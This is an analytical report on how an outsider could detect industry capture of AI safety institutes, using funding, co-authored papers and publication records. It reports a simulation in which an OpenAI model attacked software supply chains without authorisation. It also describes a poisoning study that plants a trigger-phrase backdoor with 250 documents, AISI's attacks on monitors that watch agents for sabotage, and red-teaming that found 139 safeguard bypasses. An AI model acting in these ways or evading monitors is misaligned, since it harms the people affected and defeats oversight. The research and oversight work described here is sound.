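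Free or discounted software for civil servants is harder to price, because the saving doesn't appear in any budget. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would supply their chatbots for $1 per agency. A reviewer can multiply the number of users by the ordinary business price and subtract what the government paid. If 5,000 officials had free licences that normally cost £20 a month, the discount would be worth £1.2 million a year. The use of models in AISI's own tests could be priced the same way. But access before release has no market price, and its value as leverage matters far more.

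Companies also pay for research close to an institute's work. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has promised British researchers $50 million a year in computing power for five years, according to Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*. The computing power supports work on AI agents at Oxford, Imperial College London and University College London, and none of it goes to AISI. It is worth about £37 million a year, more than half of AISI's planned core budget. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that researchers who mainly use one company's tools may design tests that reflect those tools. AISI could then adopt such a test even if it received nothing from Nvidia.

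### What happened when drug companies paid their regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) depends on industry money far more than AISI does. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the agency to review new drugs, and the fee for an application with clinical data now exceeds $4 million. According to the FDA, industry fees cover nearly half of its total budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. In return for the fees, the agency agreed to aim for review deadlines, usually ten months after it accepts a standard application for a new drug.

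Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA's approvals bunched up just before these deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

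These estimates are imprecise because manufacturers withdraw few drugs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Difficult applications may take longer and so come close to the deadline, which would explain some of the link. FDA staff disputed the findings in a letter to the journal, but Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study.

The harm seems to have come from the deadlines, which were a condition of the fees. The study doesn't show that the fees made reviewers grateful to drug companies. An outside reviewer of an AI safety institute should therefore read the terms of any company payment before totaling the amounts. Even without payment, AISI already works to a deadline that the company chooses, because its findings are most useful before the launch.

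The FDA's fees are also safer than voluntary gifts in that the law requires them and a drug company can't take its application to a more lenient agency. AI developers might be able to choose a more lenient reviewer under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers would typically select and pay these auditors, who would then have a financial reason to be lenient. A compulsory levy to fund AISI would avoid this problem, as long as the companies had no say in AISI's deadlines.

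### Government deals with the companies AISI tests

The government wants much more from developers than AISI does. In 2025 DSIT signed memoranda of understanding, which are non-binding statements of intent, with three of them. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came in February, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) in July, and DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Each combined economic plans with AISI's work:

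| Company | Economic plans | AISI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI tools for online public services; a secure supply chain for AI | Continued joint research on abilities and security risks |
| OpenAI | AI in government and business; a possible part in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | A possible new programme for sharing technical information |
| Google DeepMind | A possible "Gemini for Government" offer; automated laboratories | Priority access to models; joint research |

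DSIT published the Anthropic memorandum on the same day it renamed AISI and turned it towards security risks (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*). The timing doesn't prove a trade, because a government that had decided to put growth first could have done both anyway. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic described this as building on the memorandum, although the memorandum left future purchasing decisions open. DSIT was also using an OpenAI model to sort public responses to consultations, according to its *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*.

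The Google DeepMind memorandum has the best safeguards. It creates no financial commitments, and taking part must neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts. This rule protects rival bidders, but it also prevents ministers from rewarding the company with contracts for giving AISI good access.

These deals may put more pressure on AISI than company grants do. The £10.6 million from OpenAI and AWS went to others, while the government controls AISI's core budget. The government also has far more to lose by annoying the industry. When it announced the Google DeepMind deal, DSIT (2025) said that a technology pact with the United States had helped to secure £24.25 billion of private investment in British technology in one month. That is more than 2,000 times the two companies' contributions, though AI developers account for only part of it. The same pact promotes AI exports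 and the partnership between the two countries' institutes, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*.

DSIT's priorities showed the same imbalance. Its 2026 annual report listed ten main risks to its work, and one was a failure to attract and keep investment. None was about harm from an advanced AI model. The department also paid for AISI with 12 per cent of the £2 billion it had set aside for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for using AI to increase growth, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

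Suppose AISI finds a serious flaw in a model a week before the company is due to announce a British data centre. Even if the company doesn't complain, a minister might ask whether the report could wait, or AISI's managers might delay it because they know what the minister wants. AISI's accounts would not show this pressure, and returning OpenAI's grant would not remove it. Governments that use a company's products have another reason to be lenient. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* argues that officials who depend on OpenAI's tools will be more inclined to favour it.

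The record so far is mildly reassuring. In August 2026 AISI published its account of the hacking tests in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models attacked real targets, although the government had memoranda with both companies. Less than three months later, the Treasury announced AISI's extra £120 million. Companies also choose sites for data centres mainly for their power supply, land and planning rules, so a harsh report from AISI would rarely drive an investment away from Britain. But ministers may fear that it would, which is enough to put pressure on AISI.

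AISI left the department that signed the memoranda when it moved to the Cabinet Office in July, but the Cabinet Office is also responsible for spreading AI through public services. A reviewer could compare the dates of AISI's reports with those of investment announcements and of ministers' meetings with developers, which the government publishes. The reviewer could also use a freedom of information request to find out whether officials who work on investment see AISI's reports in draft, and if they do, AISI should be able to explain why.

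## What do papers and evaluations produced jointly with companies show?

Under the government's deal with Google DeepMind, AISI's researchers also work and publish with the company's. Outsiders can easily find this sign of exposure because researchers put their names on what they write. It is harder to interpret, since some kinds of joint work give a company far more influence than others.

### What a company can influence

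AISI writes research papers with companies, evaluates models with a company's help, and drafts methods or standards with the industry. A company's influence differs in each:

| Joint work | Question | Data | Wording | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper with company co-authors | Both sides agree it | The company may supply models or run experiments | Each author can ask for changes | Each author can cause delay |
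| Evaluation with a company's help | The institute chooses, guided by what the company explains | The company decides which version and which details to share | The institute writes, and the company may comment | The company's launch sets the timetable |
| Method or standard drafted together | It fixes the question for many later tests | Little is needed | Both sides negotiate it | The slowest party sets the pace |

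Academic custom requires every author to approve a paper before it is published, so one company co-author has something close to a veto. In an evaluation, the company can influence the results through what it tells the testers. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with supplying non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a filter works find its flaws faster, but they may look mainly at the parts the company described.

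Some evaluations would be impossible without a company's help. In July 2026 AISI described its attacks on frontier developers' internal monitors, which watch a company's own AI agents for signs of sabotage. No outsider could test these monitors unless the company allowed it.

Jointly developed testing methods attract the least attention and may matter most. The AI Security Institute found that the measured abilities of AI agents change when testers let them use more computing power. If a jointly drafted standard set a low limit on computing power, every developer's models would look less dangerous, even though nobody had altered any findings.

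Companies have had several chances to shape methods. The US center began with a consortium whose members included Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. In October 2026 AISI set out the technical practices that it thinks developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry and others to develop them. An institute can also influence companies. Irving recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that in his first days there he advised on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024.

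A poor method is not in itself a sign of industry influence. AISI helped review 445 tests of language models, and the reviewers found that popular tests often fail to measure what they are supposed to.

### Counting company co-authors

The basic measure is the share of AISI papers each year that have at least one author from a frontier developer. A reviewer can start with AISI's research page and then search arXiv, where AI researchers usually post their papers first, for both the old and new names of the institute. Most papers list the authors' employers on the first page. A paper with authors from three companies counts once in the total and once for each company, so the company figures can add up to more than the total.

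UK AISI's publications page lists papers on 33 separate dates in the year to 8 June 2026. At least two papers from that year had developer co-authors. A study of poisoned training data had three authors from Anthropic, and a paper on monitoring models' reasoning had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counting one paper per date, those two papers are roughly 6 per cent of the total. Anthropic co-authored both, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each co-authored one, or roughly 3 per cent. Several papers may share a date, which would lower these shares, and checking every first page could well turn up more company authors, which would raise them.

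AISI's blog is a larger but cruder sample. It listed 50 posts between 26 November 2025 and 26 October 2026. Judging by their titles and short summaries, five (10 per cent) describe research or testing with AI developers, or plans for it: the agreement with Google DeepMind, partnerships with Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs, the attacks on internal monitors, and the work on best practice. Another five report on named models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and their summaries all describe the work as AISI's own.

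Affiliations are an imperfect guide to who influenced a paper. AISI's web page for the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues lists 13 names without their employers. arXiv's summary pages also leave employers out, so the reviewer has to open every paper. Javier Rando, one of the Anthropic authors, also gave ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, as an affiliation. If he had listed only ETH Zurich, he would not have been counted as an Anthropic author. An AISI researcher who joins OpenAI a month after publication still counts as AISI staff. A company isn't counted if it supplied the model and commented on the draft but has no author on the paper.

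The count also gives a paper with one company author among forty the same weight as a paper with three among thirteen. A reviewer could use fractions instead, counting the poisoning study as 3/13 (23 per cent) of a company paper, but that would understate Anthropic's part in it.

### Who did what in the poisoning study

Poisoning a model means planting documents in its training data so that it misbehaves on cue. In earlier studies, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents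 were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

Four of the authors worked at AISI, three at Anthropic and six at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Rando designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the smaller experiments. Xander Davies of AISI and Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute ran the tests that led to the central idea. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of AISI, led the project, and Kirk led the writing. The idea and most of the wording therefore came from the two public institutes, and the main data came from Anthropic.

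The later experiments altered models from Meta and OpenAI, and none of the main experiments used Anthropic's Claude, which might make a reader suspicious. This would be a serious flaw if the study had ranked companies by safety, but it examined a weakness that all such models probably share. The result was bad news for Anthropic too, because it implies that attacks do not get harder as models grow. Anthropic published its own account of the study, with the caveat that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

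Irving thinks research that needs very large training runs or full access to the most advanced models is easiest to do inside a company. The poisoning study used much smaller models, but training 72 of them from scratch takes a lot of computing power, so AISI had a good reason to want a partner.

### The research agreement with Google DeepMind

In December 2025 AISI and Google DeepMind signed a research agreement as part of the company's wider deal with the government. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists two initial topics, monitoring models' reasoning and AI's effect on the economy. Isaac and Larter (2025), writing for the company in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, added a third, whether a chatbot can harm its users' wellbeing while following instructions correctly. They wrote that the joint research focuses on areas where Google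 DeepMind's expertise can help. The company will share its own models and data, and the two sides will publish together. None of the topics is an assessment of Gemini, the company's main model, and AISI had begun testing the company's models two years before the agreement.

The agreement gives Google DeepMind a part in the choice of question, the data and the wording. The choice of question matters because AISI has a limited number of researchers. Its research agenda gives priority to risks that could cause severe harm and threaten national security, and the labour market hardly fits that description. But the choice of topic is weak evidence that Google DeepMind steered AISI, because ministers wanted this work too. The government's memorandum with the company, published by DSIT, mentions economic effects, and in February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of productivity at work alongside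 the government's new Future of Work Unit.

It would be more worrying if AISI had made room for this subject by dropping one that was awkward for Google. To check, a reviewer could compare AISI's research plans from before and after the agreement. The results are harder to assess so far, because none of the next 45 posts on AISI's blog mentions Google DeepMind in its title or summary.

### The joint tests of 2024 and what came after

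Governments can also produce joint work with each other, using models that a company supplies. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed that their institutes would test models together. The institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published the results that November, and did the same with OpenAI's o1 in December.

Since then, AISI's blog has announced no joint UK–US pre-release test of an American model. In September 2025 the two institutes described their work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, but both AISI and NIST referred readers to the companies' own posts for details. Their next joint report on a named model, in July 2026, was about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

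That finding suits American developers, but the center's mandate requires it to assess the systems of foreign rivals. This is a simpler explanation than the one a reviewer might suspect, that the institutes now prefer to criticise foreign companies. AISI also published a less convenient result that month. It found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

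### What medicine found about sponsored studies

Nobody has measured whether company co-authors change the conclusions of AISI's papers, but medical researchers have studied the question for decades. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues reviewed that research for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by drug or device makers with other studies. Together, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

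| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the sponsor | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the sponsor | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the sponsor | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

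A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64 per cent of the sponsored ones would. The harms figure is too imprecise to support a conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low in quality. Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, because companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work.

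The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks for bias, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that these checks cannot explain the bias. Sponsors can influence a study through its question, its design, or the "spin" in its conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For instance, a company can test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise well-run trial. A reviewer who checks only that an AI evaluation was done competently could miss the same kind of bias.

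*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* addresses co-authorship more directly. It compared 409 industry-sponsored trials, and the results favoured the sponsor in 91.5 per cent of those with an industry author and 78.8 per cent of those without. But companies may be more eager to put their names to trials that went well, and heavily cited trials are not typical.

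These findings apply best to AI work that rates a company's product, such as an evaluation of a new Claude or ChatGPT model, because the results can favour the product, as they can in a drug trial. The poisoning study did not rate a product and was closer to basic science. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about how industry funding affects basic science, though what they do know is "not reassuring".

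Even general research can favour a whole industry. Developers use models' written reasoning as evidence that the models are safe, so they would all gain from a paper that overstated how reliable this evidence is. Google DeepMind therefore has more at stake in the first topic of its agreement with AISI than Anthropic had in the poisoning study.

Comparing AISI's joint and independent papers statistically would take too long. Suppose the industry liked the conclusions of half of the independent papers, and liked those of the joint papers 1.27 times as often. A reviewer would need about 200 papers of each kind to detect the difference reliably, which is roughly 12 years of output at AISI's present rate, even if half of its papers were joint. The reviewer would do better to read the few joint papers closely and compare their conclusions with their results.

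### Which co-authors should worry a reviewer

The clearest warning would be a company co-writing the assessment of its own model. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines auditing as "rigorous third-party evaluation", and an evaluation is no longer third-party when the company being tested helps write it. A reviewer can easily check the author list for this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests that included an unreleased version of Claude, has only five authors. An Anthropic employee among them would be a much worse sign than the three who co-wrote the poisoning study.

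A company co-author on a paper about a general weakness is no cause for alarm, especially when the company would not welcome the finding. There is somewhat more reason for concern when a developer helps design a test on which AISI will later score its models, because it could make the test easier, or when it co-writes an assessment of a rival's model, because it has a reason to be harsh. In both cases the reviewer should find out who proposed the question and who could change the text.

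Close research ties have not prevented AISI from publishing harsh findings. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation more often than the company's earlier models did. By then, OpenAI had worked with AISI for more than a year and contributed to its grant fund.

AISI could make joint papers much easier to judge by publishing the terms on which it wrote them. Souly and colleagues already state who designed and ran each set of experiments. They could add a sentence on whether Anthropic had the right to delay or block the paper's publication.

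## Can an outsider detect findings that were softened or withheld?

An institute softens a finding when it publishes something milder than its own results support, and withholds one when it publishes nothing about it. Softened and withheld findings are the main sign of capture in an institute's conduct, and the hardest to see, because outsiders rarely get the drafts. A reviewer who learned that a company had the right to block a paper would still not know whether it had ever used that right. The institute may still have told ministers everything in private, which would make the fault much smaller, but outsiders can't see that either.

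A reviewer can compare what the institute published with something the institute didn't control, such as another tester's results or an old copy of a web page. These comparisons seldom prove anything, but they can show which questions to ask and occasionally clear an institute of suspicion.

### Comparing two testers of the same model

American bank supervision shows how well this can work. State-chartered banks have two examiners, one state and one federal. After a 1994 law, the two took turns examining most of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate each bank from 1 (the best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings the two gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, a bank couldn't choose the gentler examiner, and neither examiner saw only the weaker banks.

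Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 per cent. Federal examiners also made 69 per cent of the more serious downgrades, to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners upgraded banks more often, which partly offset the federal downgrades. The gap between them was widest in the score for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also seem to have tidied their accounts before federal visits, so the true gap was probably larger. The leniency had consequences, since more banks failed in the states with the most lenient examiners.

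The method revealed a gap, but the cause was much less clear. In a draft circulated under the same title, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) said that capture by "industry constituents" could explain some of the differences between states. A year later they found no support for corruption, including favours in return for future jobs. They attributed state examiners' leniency mainly to concern for the local economy, especially unemployment, and to a shortage of money and skilled staff. One of the four, Lucca, worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the Federal Reserve's examiners came out as the toughest. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a reviewer of AI institutes should also check whether the people making a comparison have ties to any of the bodies being compared.

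The AI version would compare an institute's results with those of an independent tester, such as METR or Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. The reviewer needs two reports on the same version of a model, about the same danger, and preferably using the same test. Such pairs are hard to find, because testers choose their own subjects and AI has no equivalent of the 1-to-5 bank rating.

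AISI and the US center have come closest to a matched pair of evaluations, on two Chinese models. The center, publishing as CAISI (2026), found that GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier. AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the leading closed models on hacking, so the two institutes roughly agree on GLM-5.2.

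The center and AISI seem to disagree on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center put eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The apparent disagreement probably arises because the center's figure covers the model's overall abilities, whereas AISI measured only hacking. The center's own results for GLM-5.2 also differ by subject, placing it about six months behind overall and four on hacking. A reviewer who missed this distinction, and knew that the center's mandate leans towards American industry, might suspect the center of making a rival look weak.

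Unequal access also affects the comparison. AISI often tests a model with some of its safety filters off, while another tester may get only the ordinary version, so it is unsurprising if AISI reports a danger that the other tester missed. It is more interesting if a tester with less access reports a danger that AISI's report on the same version leaves out. In that case AISI didn't look for the danger, failed to find it, or chose not to mention it, and the reviewer can ask which.

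METR and Apollo Research also need the developers' cooperation. Two testers who both fear losing access may soften their findings to a similar degree, so agreement between them is only weak reassurance.

Agarwal and colleagues also had 15 years of examinations to work with, while a reviewer of AISI might find five matched pairs. If AISI were the milder tester in all five, that would be worth pursuing, since two equally tough testers would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time. A result of four out of five would happen by chance about 16 per cent of the time, too often to support an accusation.

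### Looking for suspicious clusters and testing again

A tester who softens results has a reason to report them just within a limit. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must have an annual audit, and every plant chose and paid its own auditor until an experiment changed the rules for some of them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found an implausible number of readings just below the legal limit. When independent technicians measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks, the true levels were typically higher. In 29 per cent of cases, the auditor had reported a reading as legal when it wasn't. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. For most plants, that was less than a proper audit would have cost, so auditors had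 probably not taken some of the readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and ran for two years. Duflo and her colleagues chose half of the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
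- Technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate those visits showed them to be.

Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The plants then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. A reviewer of AI institutes who only counted staff ties could miss this kind of effect, because the auditors' incentives had changed but their backgrounds hadn't. However, Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed, though some non-experimental evidence suggested that the accuracy payments helped.

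AISI is better placed than Gujarat's old auditors because taxpayers pay it, whereas the plants paid the auditors. But a developer that can refuse to give AISI access to a model has some of the power of a plant that can dismiss its auditor. The private audits that the FRONTIER Act would require in the United States look much more like the old Gujarat system.

Clustering is harder to look for in AI. AISI doesn't pass or fail models, so there is no legal limit for results to cluster just below. The closest equivalent is in some developers' safety policies, where they promise stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of danger. A reviewer could collect every published result that bears on such a level and check whether suspiciously many fall just short of it. With a few dozen results, and levels that companies often define in words rather than numbers, only a very strong pattern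 would stand out.

Retesting is more promising, particularly for open-weight models, which a second tester can run without the developer's permission. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied partly on a public set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. A university could download the same model, repeat that part and compare the scores.

The repeat would not match exactly even if everyone were honest. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in five would succeed at most once in ten attempts 38 per cent of the time. The two tests should also use the same limit on computing power, since a higher limit raises agents' scores.

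An outsider can't retest a closed model without the company's help, and the company may have changed the model since AISI tested it. A foreign institute could repeat a random 20 per cent of AISI's evaluations, the share used in Gujarat, on a saved copy of the version AISI tested. AISI's staff wouldn't know in advance which evaluations would be repeated, so they would have a reason to report all of them accurately. AISI already has an agreement with its Australian counterpart to share findings and work on methods, but developers would still have to consent to the repeat tests.

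### Reading the institute's report beside the company's

Companies usually summarise outside tests in a model's system card. A reviewer can list every finding in the institute's own report, look for the matching passage in the card, and mark the card's version as the same, milder, stronger or missing. This comparison takes an afternoon and needs no special access.

The results are easy to misread, though. If the card is milder than the institute's report, the company, not the institute, has softened the finding. If the card includes a bad result that the institute's report leaves out, the institute is unlikely to have omitted it to protect the company, since the company published it anyway. The institute's reaction might count against it, because an institute that repeatedly lets companies misdescribe its findings and never publishes a correction is giving them something valuable.

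AISI and OpenAI both published accounts of AISI's 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards, and OpenAI's is fuller. CyberScoop reported that the work ran from May to August, covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and concentrated on stopping the models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI said it had supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. AISI's post that September matches this description of its access.

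A reviewer has almost nothing to compare on the findings, because AISI left the details to the companies. The companies' accounts were not all flattering. CyberScoop's article mentions that researchers found a way to take over another user's agent that worked half the time. But OpenAI decided how to describe its own weaknesses, and AISI had no detailed text to check against OpenAI's. A reviewer can make this comparison only if the institute writes up its own results.

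AISI has since done this more often. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models". The wording is strong, but it is a poor test case for the method because it advertises the model as well as warning about it. Anthropic would have little reason to tone it down, and AISI would risk little by publishing it. Findings about weak safeguards or bad behaviour are a better test, because no company wants to repeat them.

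### Counting tests and reports

An outsider can calculate the proportion of tests that lead to a published report if the institute reveals how many tests it has done. The US center has revealed this at least once. On 5 May 2026 the center, then called CAISI, announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of models that companies had not yet released. By that date it had published four reports on named models, two on its joint tests with AISI in 2024 and two on DeepSeek's models, which is under 10 per cent of the total. The announcement seems to count only evaluations under the center's agreements with developers. If so, the DeepSeek reports should be excluded and the proportion is under 5 per cent.

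The published reports also cover Chinese models much more than American ones. NIST's list of the center's work shows five reports on named models since the reorganisation of June 2025, all about Chinese models: two on DeepSeek's, two on Z.ai's and the joint report on Kimi K3. The center was testing American models throughout this period, but they appear in these reports only for comparison. The text of the Kimi K3 report refers to them only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

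Capture could explain this pattern, but so could several other things. The center's mandate requires it to assess adversaries' systems. It needs nobody's permission to test a model that anyone can download, and it has no agreement with Z.ai that a harsh report could endanger. The center kept publishing its reports on Chinese models after officials told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its findings, an instruction that Senator Ted Budd protested in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

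The reports on Chinese models also contain findings that American companies won't have liked. In September 2025 the center, writing as CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on performance, cost, security and adoption. By May 2026 it had changed its conclusion about cost, finding that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven tests, according to Digital Watch. If the center had only wanted to promote American products, it could have left that out.

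The public still loses information about American models. A business can learn from the center that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do, or that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Budd's letter praises this work because it helps businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". The center has published no comparable report since June 2025 to help a business choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

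AISI does publish reports on American models, though not equally. This table counts the posts on AISI's blog from November 2024 to 26 October 2026 that name a developer's model in the title or summary:

| Developer | Posts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (one post); Mythos Preview; Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | o1; GPT-5.5; GPT-6 Astra |
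| Chinese companies | 2 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (one post); Kimi K3 |
| Google | 0 | None |

Google's absence is the most striking thing in the table. AISI has been testing the company's models since about the end of 2023, and The New York Times named Gemini among the models in which AISI had found major safety gaps, so AISI had something to report. Gemini may appear in the body of posts that compare several models, such as one on how seven models handled simulated attacks, so a reviewer should search the full text before drawing any conclusion. AISI may also have focused on the models that worried it most, which in 2026 were Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

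To go further, a reviewer needs to know how many Google models AISI tested. Suppose AISI writes publicly about one in three of the models it tests, whoever made them. If it had tested five Google models, there would be a 13 per cent chance that it published nothing about any of them. If it had tested 15, the chance would be about 0.2 per cent, and Google's research agreement with AISI would start to look relevant. AISI could settle this by publishing a table of the number of evaluations per company, which would not help an attacker.

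The time that an institute takes to publish is easier to measure:

| Model | Release or announcement | Institute's report | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | 13 April, AISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July, US center | 31 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July, both | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 28 September, AISI | 25 |

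These delays give no reason to think that American companies could hold reports back. The longest was for a Chinese model whose developer had no say in when the report came out, so a month's wait is not suspicious in itself. The 25 days for GPT-6 Astra may also overstate the delay, because the post described a new evaluation that AISI may have finished only shortly before. A reviewer would need data on many more than four models to compare companies properly.

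The center's report on GLM-5.2 gives the date the center finished its assessment, 8 July, as well as the publication date. Every institute should do the same. Outsiders can therefore see that testing and writing took up to 22 days and that the report then waited nine days for release. If a company could object to the report, it would have done so mostly in those nine days. With both dates for every report, a reviewer could see whether finished reports on some companies' models waited longer than reports on others'.

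Counting reports shows that an institute kept something back, but not whether the missing reports were embarrassing, dull or dangerous to publish. An institute could also raise its score by publishing many bland reports.

### Old web pages, leaks and official answers

Institutes and their parent departments sometimes change or delete what they have published. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of the center's testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. The department posted the announcement on 5 May. By 11 May the link led to an error message, and later to the center's website. Neither the department nor the White House gave Reuters an immediate explanation.

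The deletion hid little in this case because NIST issued its own announcement of the agreements and newspapers had covered them. But NIST's announcement is also the source for the figure of more than 40 evaluations, so a reviewer could lose important evidence if that one page disappeared. Public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of many pages, and a reviewer can ask them to save a new report on the day it comes out.

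Saved copies are most useful for reports that an institute has revised. The Kimi K3 assessment came out on 23 July, and the current version has a note that the institutes updated it on 12 August, but no description of what changed. They may have corrected a typing error or added a result. A reviewer with a copy from July could find out in a few minutes by comparing the two texts with a program that marks the differences. The earlier published version is also the closest thing to a draft that outsiders can normally get, though a company that wanted a finding softened would try to have it changed before publication.

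Leaks can reveal what an institute never published. The best documented case in the United States began in October 2024, when about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST organised the exercise with Humane Intelligence, which runs such tests. The targets included Meta's Llama model and products from three smaller companies. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, but NIST never published the report. Wired magazine revealed this in August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

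A participant in the exercise confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, that the report existed and never came out. The post is good evidence for that because the participant helped write the report. It doesn't say why the report never came out, noting only that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions.

Wired's sources said that NIST held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that officials disliked how it treated diversity-related topics. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment to Wired. Nobody quoted in The Decoder's account blamed Meta or the other companies, although the companies had representatives present and benefited from the report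 being withheld.

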